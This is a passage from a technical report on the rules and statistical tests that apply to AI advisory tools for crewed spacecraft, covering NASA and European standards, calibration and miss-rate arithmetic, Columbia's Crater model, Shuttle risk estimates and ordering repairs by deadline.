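NASA-STD-8739.8 calls for tests of loaded data that affect hazardous behaviour. This arguably covers a neural network's weights, which are loaded data. Engineers can check a stored pressure limit against the tank's design, but a single weight has no correct value to check it against, so they can only test what the whole network does.

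### Human-rating requirements that affect the tool

Human rating applies to the whole vehicle, and NASA has two sets of technical requirements for it, which share much of their wording. The general set is NASA-STD-8719.29 (NASA, 2023). The other set, HEOMD-003, which Bayt describes, is for deep-space systems such as landers and habitats. It does not apply in low Earth orbit or to Orion, its rocket and their ground systems, which come under NASA's older human-rating directive.

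Both define critical software by what its behaviour could lead to, and count wrong outputs as hazardous behaviour. If wrong advice could lead to a death, the vehicle needs some way to limit the damage. NASA explains that engineers can rarely prove that complex software has no hazardous behaviour. A builder should therefore assume that the tool will sometimes be wrong and show how the crew would survive those errors.

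**Failure tolerance.** A crewed vehicle must survive at least one failure without a catastrophe, though some parts, such as the main structure, are exempt. Adding a second copy of the tool doesn't help much, because identical copies with the same data would miss the same faults. If one copy missed 2 per cent of dangerous faults, two copies would still miss 2 per cent. If the second tool were different and also missed 2 per cent, but independently of the first, both would miss only 0.04 per cent (0.02 × 0.02).

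Bayt calls this a software common-mode failure and gives three ways to handle it. The preferred one is a separate means of controlling the hazard, possibly with different software. If there is enough time before the harm occurs, the crew or the vehicle can instead recover the failed software. Otherwise the programme can accept the risk but must document why. For the scrubber tool, a fixed alarm and the rule that the crew assumes a one-hour time to effect could provide the separate means. Breathing masks would not count, because NASA does not allow emergency equipment to supply the required failure tolerance.

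**Crew control and override.** The crew must be able to monitor and control the vehicle wherever this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe. They must also be able to override high-level automation, unless switching to manual control would itself be catastrophic. For steering, NASA adds that letting the crew choose among options the automation offers is not enough. If designers applied the same principle to repairs, the crew could add a task that the tool had left out and see the readings behind the ranking.

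NPR 7150.2D requires at least two independent actions for an operator to override a software function, which protects against accidents. That makes sense for silencing an alarm, but requiring two actions every time an astronaut ignores a recommendation would discourage the crew from questioning the tool. Since advice isn't a control function, the builder has good grounds for not applying the requirement to recommendations.

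**Protection against wrong commands.** The vehicle must survive at least one inadvertent action by an operator, even after some other system has failed. This protects against slips, such as pressing the wrong button, but not clearly against commission errors, because an astronaut who follows bad advice acts deliberately. Bayt also gives a broader order of preference for handling human error: prevent it, make it less likely and easier to correct, and limit its effects. A builder should ask the hazard analysts to include commission errors explicitly.

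**Crew survival.** HEOMD-003 requires programmes to work out how a crew could survive each phase of a mission, taking into account emergencies such as fire and loss of pressure. Functions that keep the crew alive must not depend on Earth, so if designers count a life-support tool among those functions, it could not run on a server in Houston. NASA-STD-8719.29 requires the ability to abort from Earth orbit, on the way to the Moon, from lunar orbit and during a lunar descent. It has no equivalent section for Mars, so a builder cannot rely on an abort to protect the crew from a Mars tool's mistakes.

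### NASA's advice on AI

None of these requirements is specific to AI. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, topic 8.25 of the software handbook, covers everything from small trained models to agents that use tools. It contains three statements that at first seem to conflict:

- Projects should limit AI to uses that are not safety-critical unless "the appropriate authority" has approved an AI safety case and risk controls.
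- No provable means yet exists to certify AI for safety-critical roles.
- Projects can use AI as safety-critical code if they develop and vet a plan for its development, training and testing.

The statements are compatible if approval means judging that the evidence is good enough. NASA can do that without proof that the software is safe, but it has to accept the remaining uncertainty. The handbook does not specify who the appropriate authority is, so a builder should find out before starting work. The project also has to explain why it needs AI in a safety-critical application, and whether anything will check the AI's output before it leads to an action.

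Because there is no provable method, NASA also calls for human oversight and independent verification. A specialist in Houston can provide both, but on the way to Mars, the person overseeing the tool may be the astronaut who needed it because no specialist was available. A fixed program that checks the tool's advice may be more realistic there than a second human opinion.

NASA also recommends using AI only where nobody can write explicit rules or the task is inherently statistical, which could reduce the problem considerably. Sorting repairs by time to effect takes a line of ordinary code, but estimating that time from a noisy pressure reading may need a learned model. If the builder confines the AI to estimating that time, testers can check its estimates against known faults and test the sorting code conventionally.

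The topic sets a minimum of six documents. For the repair version of the tool, they might contain the following:

| Document | Possible contents for the repair tool |
|---|---|
| AI suitability assessment | Why ordinary code cannot do the job, and how much error the crew can tolerate |
| Evaluation plan and benchmarks | The faults in the tests, the pass mark, and how to check the tool during flight |
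| Data provenance and quality reports | Where the training data came from, and how closely the older equipment resembles the new ship's |
| AI safety case | Hazards such as a confident wrong ranking, the controls on them, the permitted conditions of use and the remaining risk |
| Security threat model and red-team findings | How an attacker could corrupt the model or its inputs, and what happened when testers tried |
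| Architecture contracts and substitution plan | How the parts connect, and how to replace the model without disturbing the rest |

An AI safety case is an assurance case for an AI system. *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry* (Casey, Naik and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of structured argument for an AI that monitors data from a robotic arm in human spaceflight. The argument covers the AI's detection rate, its false alarms, and whether operators who trust it might become complacent.

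NASA also expects the software to show its uncertainty and, when its confidence is low, to offer several candidates, pass the question to a person or decline to answer. The statement of use has to cover cases where the software declines to answer, as the scrubber tool's statement does with its five-minute limit.

A related handbook topic, NASA's *Software Certification in Human-Rated Missions*, lists the evidence for certifying crewed flight software. The list includes approval of every use of AI in flight software before deployment and a demonstration that the displayed confidence levels are correct for all critical AI decisions. The second item amounts to showing that the tool is calibrated. When it displays a 90 per cent probability that a valve has failed, the valve should have failed in about nine out of ten such cases.

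### Why the ISS standard does not fit learned systems

On the ISS, the main rules for computers that control equipment are in SSP 50038, *Computer-Based Control System Safety Requirements*. In her master's thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Spaceflight Safety-Critical Systems*, Bosch (2026) compares the standard with the properties of modern AI and identifies three that it does not cover: probabilistic behaviour, opacity and dependence on training data. She concludes that no governing standard covers the safe integration of AI into computer-based control systems in human spaceflight.

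A scrubber controller illustrates each of them. A conventional controller might open a valve whenever pressure passes a limit, and a tester can check that it does. A learned controller might choose correctly in 99 per cent of cases, so the tester must decide whether that is enough. If the conventional controller opens the wrong valve, an engineer can find the faulty line of code, but the learned controller may have no such line. If the learned controller was trained only on data from new scrubbers, it may also fail on a worn one even though its software hasn't changed.

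Bosch sorts AI systems by four characteristics that affect safety: whether they are deterministic, how transparent they are, how much they depend on data and how predictably they fail. She proposes requirements that define a safe operating envelope for each type, meaning the conditions and restrictions under which it may be part of a control system. For a scrubber, the requirements might limit the AI to the range of pressures in its training data and have a fixed program take over outside that range.

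Bosch applied the requirements to life-support cases and compared them with SSP 50038 and with approaches from aviation and other fields. She found that the requirements fill gaps in the space rules and agree with the other approaches. This is evidence that the framework covers the right subjects, but showing that a system built to it would be safe would require tests of actual systems.

An advisory tool might not come under SSP 50038, because the standard concerns computer-based control. The tool could still be safety-critical under NASA's broader criteria. A builder who later lets the tool close a valve would also have to meet the control requirements.

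### Other rules and guidance on AI

US federal agencies must also follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive them in particular cases. The repair version of the tool would probably qualify as high-impact, unlike the experiment version. Some of the required work is also in topic 8.25, but NASA cannot treat the memorandum as optional.

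The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much of the decision-making it does. *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a 2021 set of NASA slides by Brat, reproduces the levels from a draft. Software that gathers or analyses information is level 1A, and software that supports a decision is level 1B. At level 2 the software decides and acts while a person oversees it, and level 3 allows it more autonomy. Both versions of the ranking tool would be level 1B, even though one could contribute to a death and the other could at worst waste a few hours. The level therefore can't replace a hazard analysis, and EASA also asks for a safety assessment.

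EASA's guidance covers data, which NASA's code coverage rules do not. For example, it calls for independent training and test sets. Brat explains that this is difficult with video because two frames taken a moment apart are almost identical, so a network trained on one will do misleadingly well on the other. His team assigned whole blocks of video to either training or testing and discarded the frames at the edges. Spacecraft telemetry is also a series of readings over time, so splitting it at random would cause the same problem.

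A handbook from ECSS (2024), the body that writes standards for European space projects, classifies how machine learning systems fail and describes a "safety cage", which separates warning states from catastrophic ones. A safety cage is generally a simple program that monitors a learned system and intervenes before it reaches a dangerous state. For the repair tool, it might block any list that puts a scrubber with one hour left below a task that can wait until tomorrow. Thales Alenia Space (2025), a European spacecraft manufacturer, examined how current ECSS standards apply to AI. It still found limitations in them and called the emerging rules fragmented.

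### Who has to follow the rules

NASA's directives bind its own centres, but bind contractors only to the extent their contracts specify. NASA uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Most of topic 8.25 uses "should", so a project can depart from it more easily than from NPR 7150.2D, where NASA's technical authorities must approve any relief from a requirement. The ordinary software requirements still apply to AI.

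| Document | Edition | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| NPR 7150.2 | D, March 2022 | NASA, and contractors through their contracts |
| NASA-STD-8739.8 | B, September 2022 | NASA projects and their suppliers, through NPR 7150.2 and contracts |
| NASA-STD-8719.29 | First release, December 2023 | Crewed systems that NASA develops, operates or uses for its own missions |
| HEOMD-003 | B, May 2024 | Deep-space systems for NASA crews, except Orion, its rocket and ground systems |
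| SSP 50038 | B | ISS participants, for flight control computers |
| M-25-21 | April 2025 | US federal agencies |
| Topic 8.25, EASA's guidance and the ECSS handbook | Various | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator requires them |

A builder in December 2026 should check these editions before signing a contract. NPR 7150.2D expires on 8 March 2027, so a project that starts now will probably outlast it. In the foreword to NASA-STD-8719.29, NASA announced a revision to account for its Moon and Mars plans and its commercial partnerships. A published copy of that standard has both an approval date and a warning not to use it before approval, so it is worth asking NASA for the signed version.

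Private crewed flights are mostly outside these rules. NASA counts a flight as its own if the agency keeps authority over mission decisions and responsibility for crew safety. A company that flies its own customers on its own authority does not need NASA's human rating. If the flight visits the ISS, the company's agreement with NASA may impose some of the station's requirements.

In the United States, a private launch needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to the FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2020), applicants must identify every computing system that matters for safety and meet requirements that depend on how critical each one is. But the regulation behind this guidance protects the public, and since 2004 Congress has largely barred the FAA from regulating the safety of the people on board. In 2024 it extended the bar to January 2028. A tool that ranks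 life-support repairs wrongly could kill everyone in a private spacecraft without endangering anybody on the ground. Unless a customer writes NASA's requirements into the contract, the company would decide how much evidence the tool needs.

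## Testing the risk scores

NASA wants the probabilities on a crew's display to be correct, but each builder has to work out how to show that they are. Scoring methods fail in different ways, so they need different tests.

### Where a risk score can come from

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines the probabilities of component failures and human errors into the probability of an accident. Suppose a scrubber stops if both of its fans fail or if its power supply fails. If each fan has a 1 per cent chance of failing during the voyage and the power supply has a 0.1 per cent chance, the chance that the scrubber stops is about 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001, or 0.11 per cent. This assumes that the fans fail independently and that engineers have listed every way for the scrubber to stop. If the fans fail only when dust clogs both at once, the chance is about 1.1 per cent.

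*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) describes such models as generally good at tracing how component failures combine, but typically poor at finding accidents in which parts of a system interact in ways nobody designed.

A physical simulation starts from equations instead of failure rates. It might use the volume of the cabin and the number of people in it to calculate how fast carbon dioxide will build up. A simulation can handle a fault that has never happened, provided the equations still hold and the starting conditions are right. A learned model uses patterns found in past data, so it depends on the new case resembling the old ones, which is doubtful for a new ship.

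Expert judgement is sometimes the only evidence available, and it works best when the experts have seen many similar cases and learned how they turned out. It doesn't always produce a probability. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* explains that NASA ranked possible Shuttle failures mainly by their worst outcome. Criticality 1 meant a threat to the crew or vehicle, criticality 2 a threat to the mission, and criticality 3 anything less. A remote danger and a probable one could therefore both be rated criticality 1.

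### NASA's crew health models and PRisM

NASA's models of crew health combine several of these methods. The Integrated Medical Model uses Monte Carlo simulation, which means it simulates a mission many times and in each run draws at random which of about 100 illnesses and injuries the crew suffers. According to NASA's *Crew Health and Performance Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the inputs range from flight records to expert opinion, and only about 40 per cent of the modelled conditions have ever occurred in flight. Flight records are limited because fewer than 700 people have been to space, as *Levels of evidence for human system risk evaluation* notes. A newer program, MEDPRAT, does the same job faster and can model conditions that depend on each other.

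PRisM, the Performance Risk Model, predicts how well astronauts will do their tasks. Matar, Rehm and colleagues presented it in January 2025 in *Performance Risk Model (PRisM) Proof-of-Concept*. Nobody has tested astronauts on most of the tasks a Mars crew would do, so PRisM starts with scores from tests that crews took on earlier missions and in analog missions, which simulate spaceflight on Earth. It breaks the tests and the planned tasks down into the human functions they use and compares the two. It then samples from the spread of test scores and transfers the result to the planned task according to how similar the functions are.

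Matar, Rehm and colleagues (2024) list functions such as strength, attention, memory and balance in *Crew Health and Performance Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project (CHP-PRA)*, a set of slides on an earlier stage of the work. They say they wanted a new method because the established models of human error count mistakes but ignore degrees of performance, use very general tasks, and were never meant for long missions.

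PRisM's central assumption is that tasks that use the same functions will be impaired in the same way. Moudy, Peters and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Predicting Spaceflight Operational Performance From Sensorimotor Assessment Tasks*, disorienting 41 non-astronauts with weights and electrical stimulation of the balance organs. The participants did seven short exercises, such as getting up after a fall, and then two simulated work tasks, climbing out of a capsule and moving bags during a surface walk.

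A statistical model used the exercises to predict results that the researchers had held back. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.35 for the capsule and 0.53 for the bags. The average error for the capsule was 12.8 seconds. The exercises therefore predict performance to some extent, though the researchers had designed them to mimic the movements of a surface walk. Using a memory test to predict how well someone diagnoses a power fault would be a bigger step, and PRisM would need its own evidence for that.

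NASA plans to combine PRisM with MEDPRAT. In an early demonstration of the combined approach, Gokoglu, Gilkey and colleagues (2023), in *Crew Health and Performance System Probabilistic Risk Assessment (CHP-PRA)*, estimated that a Mars mission would lose about one day of crew time without exercise equipment. The model assumed, among other things, that the benefits of aerobic and resistance exercise simply add together. The team accepted estimates to the nearest power of ten, and warned that the model was not meant for decisions and did not carry all known uncertainty through to the result. Munster, Matar and colleagues (2024), in *Strategy for Risk Quantification of Spaceflight Crew Health and Performance*, still rated the model's credibility for decision-making as low.

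### Calibration, the Brier score and the miss rate

Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the events happen. Testers can check ranges in the same way, because a 90 per cent range should contain the true value about nine times in ten.

In *IMPACT Real World System Validation*, Boley, Hilmers and colleagues made such a comparison for IMPACT, the planning tool that contains MEDPRAT. They simulated 32 ISS missions and 21 Shuttle missions, each 200,000 times, and compared the predicted and recorded numbers of medical events. If the 90 per cent ranges were well calibrated, about 48 of the 53 missions should have fallen inside them, but only 29 did. The tool predicted too many events for 22 missions and too few for two, so its errors were mostly on the cautious side. Running more simulations would not have helped, because it reduces random noise but does not correct wrong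 illness rates.

There was less evidence for individual conditions. Of 119 conditions on the ISS missions, 50 were in range, 17 were out of range, and 52 had occurred too rarely to judge. Boley and colleagues advise against treating the comparison as a pass or fail.

Testers also need data that the model has not already used. Myers, Garcia and colleagues checked the older model against 52 missions that were not in its main database (*Comparison of the Integrated Medical Model Predictions to Real World ISS and STS Observations*). NASA then added those missions to the database, which should improve the model but means that testers can no longer use them as an independent check.

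Small samples can make a badly calibrated tool look good. Suppose a tool gives a 90 per cent probability to events whose true probability is 70 per cent. Over ten such cases, there is still a 15 per cent chance that the event will occur nine or ten times.

Neither good calibration nor a good Brier score is enough to make a tool useful. The Brier score is a common measure of error in probabilities. Testers take the tool's probability for each case, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, square the result, and average the squares across all cases. A score of 0 is perfect.

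Suppose 1 check in 100 meets a real danger, and a tool answers "1 per cent" every time. It is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.01 × (0.01 − 1)² + 0.99 × (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0099, which looks excellent. Yet the tool distinguishes nothing, because it gives the same answer for a healthy ship and a burning one. Here is how it compares with some other tools over 100 checks that include one real danger:

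| The tool's answers | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0 per cent every time | 0.0100 |
| 1 per cent every time | 0.0099 |
| 10 per cent for ten checks, including the danger, and 0 for the rest | 0.0090 |
| 30 per cent for the same ten checks and 0 for the rest | 0.0130 |
| 50 per cent for two checks, including the danger, and 0 for the rest | 0.0050 |

The tool that gives a probability of 30 per cent narrows the search to ten checks, which could be very useful to a crew. It still scores worse than the tool that always gives the same probability, because its probabilities are three times too high. Testers should therefore report calibration separately from how well the tool separates dangerous cases from safe ones, and always include the score for a constant probability for comparison.

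The miss rate is the share of real dangers that the tool fails to flag. It depends on the alert threshold. At a threshold of 5 per cent, the tool that always outputs 1 per cent misses every danger, and the tools in the last three rows of the table miss none.

### How many trials a low miss rate takes

Suppose a tool catches all *n* dangers in a test. If its true miss rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers conventionally rule out any value of *p* that would make this probability less than 5 per cent. The highest remaining value, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate. It is roughly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

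To show with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate is below 1 per cent, the tool has to catch 299 dangers out of 299. For a rate below 0.1 per cent, it has to catch 2,995 out of 2,995. If the tool misses one danger, the 1 per cent claim requires 473 trials. Only real dangers count as trials, so a year of telemetry without any adds no evidence about misses.

Real flights produce too few urgent anomalies for this test. At the ISS rate of 1.7 a year, collecting 299 would take about 176 years. Testers could replay the 33 urgent system failures from the station's first two decades, but even if the AI caught every one, that would show only that its miss rate is below about 9 per cent.

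The same arithmetic applies to the medical models. IMPACT predicts the risk that a crew member will die of a medical condition, and Boley and colleagues found its predictions consistent with the record of the 53 missions, which includes no such deaths. But if every mission carried the same risk, that record would be consistent with any risk up to about 5.5 per cent per mission. The comparison could have exposed a very bad estimate, but not a fivefold error at low levels of risk.

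### Why most alerts may be false

A tool that monitors a spacecraft continually will see far more safe readings than dangerous ones. Suppose 1 check in 1,000 meets a real danger, and the tool catches 99 per cent of dangers but also flags 1 per cent of safe checks. Over 100,000 checks, the results would be:

| | Real danger | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool raises an alert | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
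| No alert | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts are real, about 9 per cent. Catching every danger would barely change this share, since 100 of 1,099 alerts would then be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise it to about half. The crew could also check each alert with an equally accurate second instrument. If the two instruments err independently, about 91 per cent of the alerts they both raise are real, but the gain is smaller if they share a sensor or computer.

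Real dangers may be rarer than 1 in 1,000. A tool that checks once an hour makes about 8,800 checks a year, so 1.7 urgent anomalies a year would be roughly 1 in 5,000 checks. With the same accuracy, the tool would raise nearly 90 false alerts a year and fewer than two real ones. To calculate this, a builder needs both the tool's accuracy and an estimate of how common the danger will be where the tool will be used.

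The harm from a needless alert also depends on when it comes. On Artemis II, the crew received a warning of a suspected cabin leak 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn. The mission still went around the Moon, but by astronaut Victor Glover's account in *'Cabin leak suspected'* (Dobrijevic, 2026), a warning five minutes later could have changed everything. Testers should therefore place some false alarms just before decisions that the crew can't postpone.

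### What simulated faults, near misses and past flights can add

Simulation is the only practical way to reach 299 trials. Engineers can plant a known fault in a simulator or in laboratory equipment, then repeat the test with different sensor noise and at different times of day. But if the tool either recognises a fault in every variation or misses it in every variation, 299 variations on ten faults provide an amount of evidence closer to ten trials than to 299. A learned model trained on the same simulator may also have learned patterns that occur only in the simulator.

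Faults that nobody thought to simulate are a larger problem. Suppose the simulated faults resemble 80 per cent of those that will occur on the voyage. If the tool misses 1 per cent of those faults and half the rest, its overall miss rate is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 10.8 per cent. Nearly all the misses come from faults outside the test, and running more of the same simulations would not reveal them. Engineers can get some idea of how much the simulations leave out by having a separate team invent faults without seeing the builder's list.

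Near misses add real events involving real hardware. They are more common than accidents and can include interactions that a simulator leaves out. But people can interpret a near miss either as a warning or as proof that the system can handle such problems.

Insulating foam had come off the Shuttle's external tank on several flights before Columbia's last one. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) prints an email in which Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing that mission, summarised NASA's reason for continuing to fly, which was that there had been no damage that threatened safety in 112 flights. She called this reasoning "lousy", and she was right statistically, because 112 flights without such damage rule out only a risk above about 1 in 38 per flight.

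A past flight can also reveal a fault that nobody expected. When the uncrewed Artemis I capsule came back in 2022, pieces of its heat shield had broken off. Stahl (2026), in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*, explains that engineers took more than a year to find the cause. The shield was not porous enough, so hot gas built up inside and cracked it. The engineers concluded that Artemis II could fly with a similar shield on a steeper path. NASA (2026) confirmed in October that the Artemis II shield performed as expected.

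One success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent, so it is a weak test of a predicted probability. It is better evidence for the physical explanation, which made a specific prediction that could have failed. A handful of flights can therefore add credibility to a tool that bases its score on a physical cause, whereas a tool that gives only a number needs hundreds of cases.

### The Crater model and Columbia's last flight

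In January 2003, foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch. While the crew was in orbit, engineers made estimates of the foam's size and speed that the board later called remarkably accurate. A Boeing engineer then calculated the damage with Crater, an equation that predicts how deep debris will penetrate the Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles:

*p* = 0.0195 (*L*/*d*)^0.45 *d* *ρ*^0.27 (*V* − *V\**)^(2/3) / (*S*^(1/4) *ρ*ₜ^(1/6))

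Here *p* is the depth, and *L*, *d* and *ρ* are the length, diameter and density of the debris. *V* is the debris's speed perpendicular to the tile, *V\** is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and *S* and *ρ*ₜ are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 came from experiments, so the equation could be trusted only within the range they covered.

| Input | Range of the tests or the equation | Columbia's foam |
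|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |

The foam was 400 times larger than anything in the tests, but its speed, density and proportions were within the tested range, so a software check on those three inputs alone would have passed the calculation. The engineer had used Crater only twice before and had reservations about using it here, but he did not consult the more experienced analysts at another Boeing site.

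Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile itself, which suggested that hot gas could burn through the wing during re-entry. The team discounted this result because Crater had overpredicted damage in tests with small debris, and because its equation ignored the tile's denser, stronger lower layer. But the team had no test or theory to show that either argument held for a piece of foam this large. The board wrote that Crater's precision was unknown outside its tested limits.

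Engineers used a similar equation, based on tests with small pieces of ice, for the wing's carbon-composite leading edge. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and one possible path for the foam gave an impact at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that the leading edge would survive that impact. Some engineers were uncomfortable with the extrapolation, but nobody did further analysis.

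At the meeting on 24 January, managers heard that there was no threat to flight safety, with little discussion of the assumptions. The foam had made a hole in the wing's leading edge. Hot gas entered the wing during the return to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

The fatal damage was to the wing's leading edge, not the tiles, so Crater's alarming answer did not prove the equation right. Its score could have been too high or too low, which was a reason to inspect the wing. The team asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. A tool for a distant crew should flag every input outside its tested range and suggest the measurement that would best reduce the uncertainty.

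The assumptions behind a risk score should be visible. Engineers first found the debris-impact model Crater to be conservative for small debris, but over the years they came to treat this as a property of the model. Mistry (2026), in *Assumption Management in Complex Spaceflight*, argues that provisional judgements often become accepted as facts in this way. She proposes that every assumption on which a crew's survival depends should have an owner, a standard of evidence, and agreed conditions for reviewing or dropping it. Her evidence comes from past accidents rather than a trial of the method.

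The record for Crater could have stated that the evidence covered debris of up to 3 cubic inches and that any larger debris would trigger a review. An entry for the scrubber tool might state that the tool's time to effect assumes four people at rest. The life-support engineer would own the entry, and the crew would review it whenever someone exercised in the same module.

### How estimates of early Shuttle risk changed

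Engineers estimated the risk of losing a Shuttle and its crew many times, with very different results. Most of the figures below come from Benjamin and colleagues. The estimate from just after Challenger comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

| Date of estimate | Method | Risk per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
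| 1983 | The same approach with more failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| After Challenger, 1986 | Contractor's study | 1 in 78 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house PRA, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar, but without integrating the parts | 1 in 234 |
| 2003 to 2010 | Full PRA after Columbia | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| 2011, looking back at the first flight | Full PRA adjusted to the original design | 1 in 12 |

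NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. Challenger broke up on the 25th Shuttle flight. If the risk had been 1 in 10,000 per flight, the probability of a loss within the first 25 flights would have been only 0.25 per cent.

The hindsight estimate also needs some caution. At a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, the probability of 24 safe flights before Challenger was only about 12 per cent, so either the early crews were lucky or the estimate is somewhat too high. But those 24 flights could not have ruled it out, because they gave a 95 per cent upper bound on the risk of about 1 in 9 per flight. They were much weaker evidence of safety than they must have seemed to managers.

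*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the PRA from late in the programme to estimate the risk at earlier points. The estimated risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, then dropped in steps after accidents had shown engineers what to fix. Benjamin and colleagues report that after NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the tank, to comply with a workplace safety directive, more debris struck the Shuttle and the estimated risk rose by about 80 per cent. The same software that had scored the Shuttle's risk correctly before that change would have scored it incorrectly afterwards.

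Benjamin and colleagues also calculated the risk that a detailed PRA would have given just before the Challenger accident, using only the risks that people appreciated at the time. The actual risk was about five times higher. Engineers knew that cold could make the O-rings fail and that foam could damage the vehicle, but they had underestimated both dangers.

Other new rockets show a similar pattern. Across 19 launch systems, about 28 per cent of the first few launches failed to reach orbit, compared with 7 per cent over the long term. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) attributes this pattern to the fact that a PRA typically describes a mature vehicle, after testing and flights have removed many of the early causes of failure. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in an earlier version of their paper, found that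 the total risk typically halves after about 40 flights, but a Mars ship would probably never fly that many times.

One remedy is to add a margin by multiplying the calculated risk. A factor of five turns a PRA result of 1 in 500 into 1 in 100, and designers have to meet their safety target with the higher figure. The size of the factor is a judgement. It would have been about ten for the early flights of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, three for Atlas, and about one for Delta, which used parts that engineers had already improved on an earlier rocket.

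NASA's managers gave no risk figure for Artemis II, although the agency had put the risk of losing the uncrewed Artemis I capsule at 1 in 125. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission's management team, said of such figures that he was "not sure we understand what they mean in reality" (Wattles, 2026, *Unanimous vote in key risk assessment*). He pointed out that the rocket had flown only once. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* finds his reluctance sensible given the Shuttle's history. But managers who refuse to give a number still have to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and others will find that judgement harder to check.

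### Using doubtful scores to compare options

A score can be wrong in absolute terms and still show which of two options is safer. Suppose a PRA gives one repair a 0.2 per cent chance of killing someone and another a 0.4 per cent chance. If both figures are five times too low, the true risks are 1 and 2 per cent, and the first repair is still half as dangerous as the second. NASA's engineers designed the medical model for this kind of comparison. *Integrated Medical Model Verification, Validation, and Credibility* describes its purpose as forecasting relative changes in risk.

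There is some evidence that this works. Myers and colleagues ranked 14 types of medicine by how much of each the crews used and compared the order with the model's predictions. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 for the ISS missions and 0.90 for the Shuttle missions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The rankings agreed this well even though the model overpredicted the number of medical events on the ISS. The model still made at least one serious mistake. It placed steroids 13th on the ISS when they were actually fifth, so a planner who packed by rank could have run short of them.

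Comparison fails when the options differ in something the model leaves out. If the first repair needs a spacewalk, and the PRA has missed a danger of spacewalks that adds 1 percentage point, that repair's true risk is 1.2 per cent, and the second repair, at 0.4 per cent, is much safer. The medical model has a similar weakness. *Validation of the Nasa Integrated Medical Model*, a summary of the same validation by Myers, Garcia and colleagues, reports that the model overpredicted about 20 per cent of conditions for the ISS and underpredicted about 10 per cent for the Shuttle. Possible reasons include differences in medical recording and the assumption of one constant rate for both kinds of mission. A planner who used the model to compare a long mission with a short one would therefore tend to exaggerate the difference.

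Some decisions depend on the absolute level of risk. A crew deciding whether to abandon a module needs to know whether the danger is closer to 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, and knowing only that it has doubled since yesterday isn't enough. Absolute values also matter when a tool compares a medical emergency with a power fault, because the two scores come from different models and their errors can't be expected to cancel.

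A builder can test how large the errors in the scores could be before the ranking changes. If each of two scores might independently be five times too high or too low, their order is reliable only when they differ by more than a factor of 25. Risks of 0.01 and 1 per cent meet this condition, but the two repairs at 0.2 and 0.4 per cent do not, so the tool should show them to the crew as a tie.

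## Testing the order of tasks

A risk score doesn't show how long a repair takes, how soon it must be finished or who can do it, so even with perfectly accurate scores, a crew could still do its repairs in the wrong order.

### A worked example with two repairs

Suppose one astronaut has two repairs to do. Task A takes 15 minutes and must end by minute 20, or the crew loses 100 units. Task B takes 60 minutes and must end by minute 90, or the crew loses 300. Each deadline is the fault's time to effect. The units could stand for crew time, equipment or risk to life, as long as they are the same for both tasks.

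A tool that ranks by loss puts B first. The astronaut finishes B at minute 60, after A's deadline, and the crew loses 100. If the astronaut starts with A instead, A ends at minute 15 and B at minute 75. Both repairs meet their deadlines, so the crew loses nothing.

A should go first even if B's loss is 300,000, because there is time for both. If one person can meet every deadline in some order, doing the tasks in order of deadline also meets them all, provided that all the tasks are ready to start and none depends on another. Suppose an order meets every deadline but has two neighbouring tasks where the one with the later deadline comes first. If the two are swapped, the task with the earlier deadline ends sooner. The other ends when its neighbour used to, which met the earlier deadline and so meets the later one. Repeating such swaps puts all the tasks in order of deadline without missing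 a deadline.

A tool can therefore start by checking whether all the tasks fit in the time available. If they do, errors in the risk scores can't make the order worse, which is useful when the scores may be wrong by a factor of five. The scores matter once the crew has to drop a task.

Now suppose B's true deadline is minute 70. If A goes first, B ends five minutes late and the crew loses 300. If B goes first, the crew loses only A. Sorting by deadline still puts A first, which is now the worse choice.

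| Order | Loss if B must end by minute 90 | Loss if B must end by minute 70 |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0 | 300 |
| B first | 100 | 100 |

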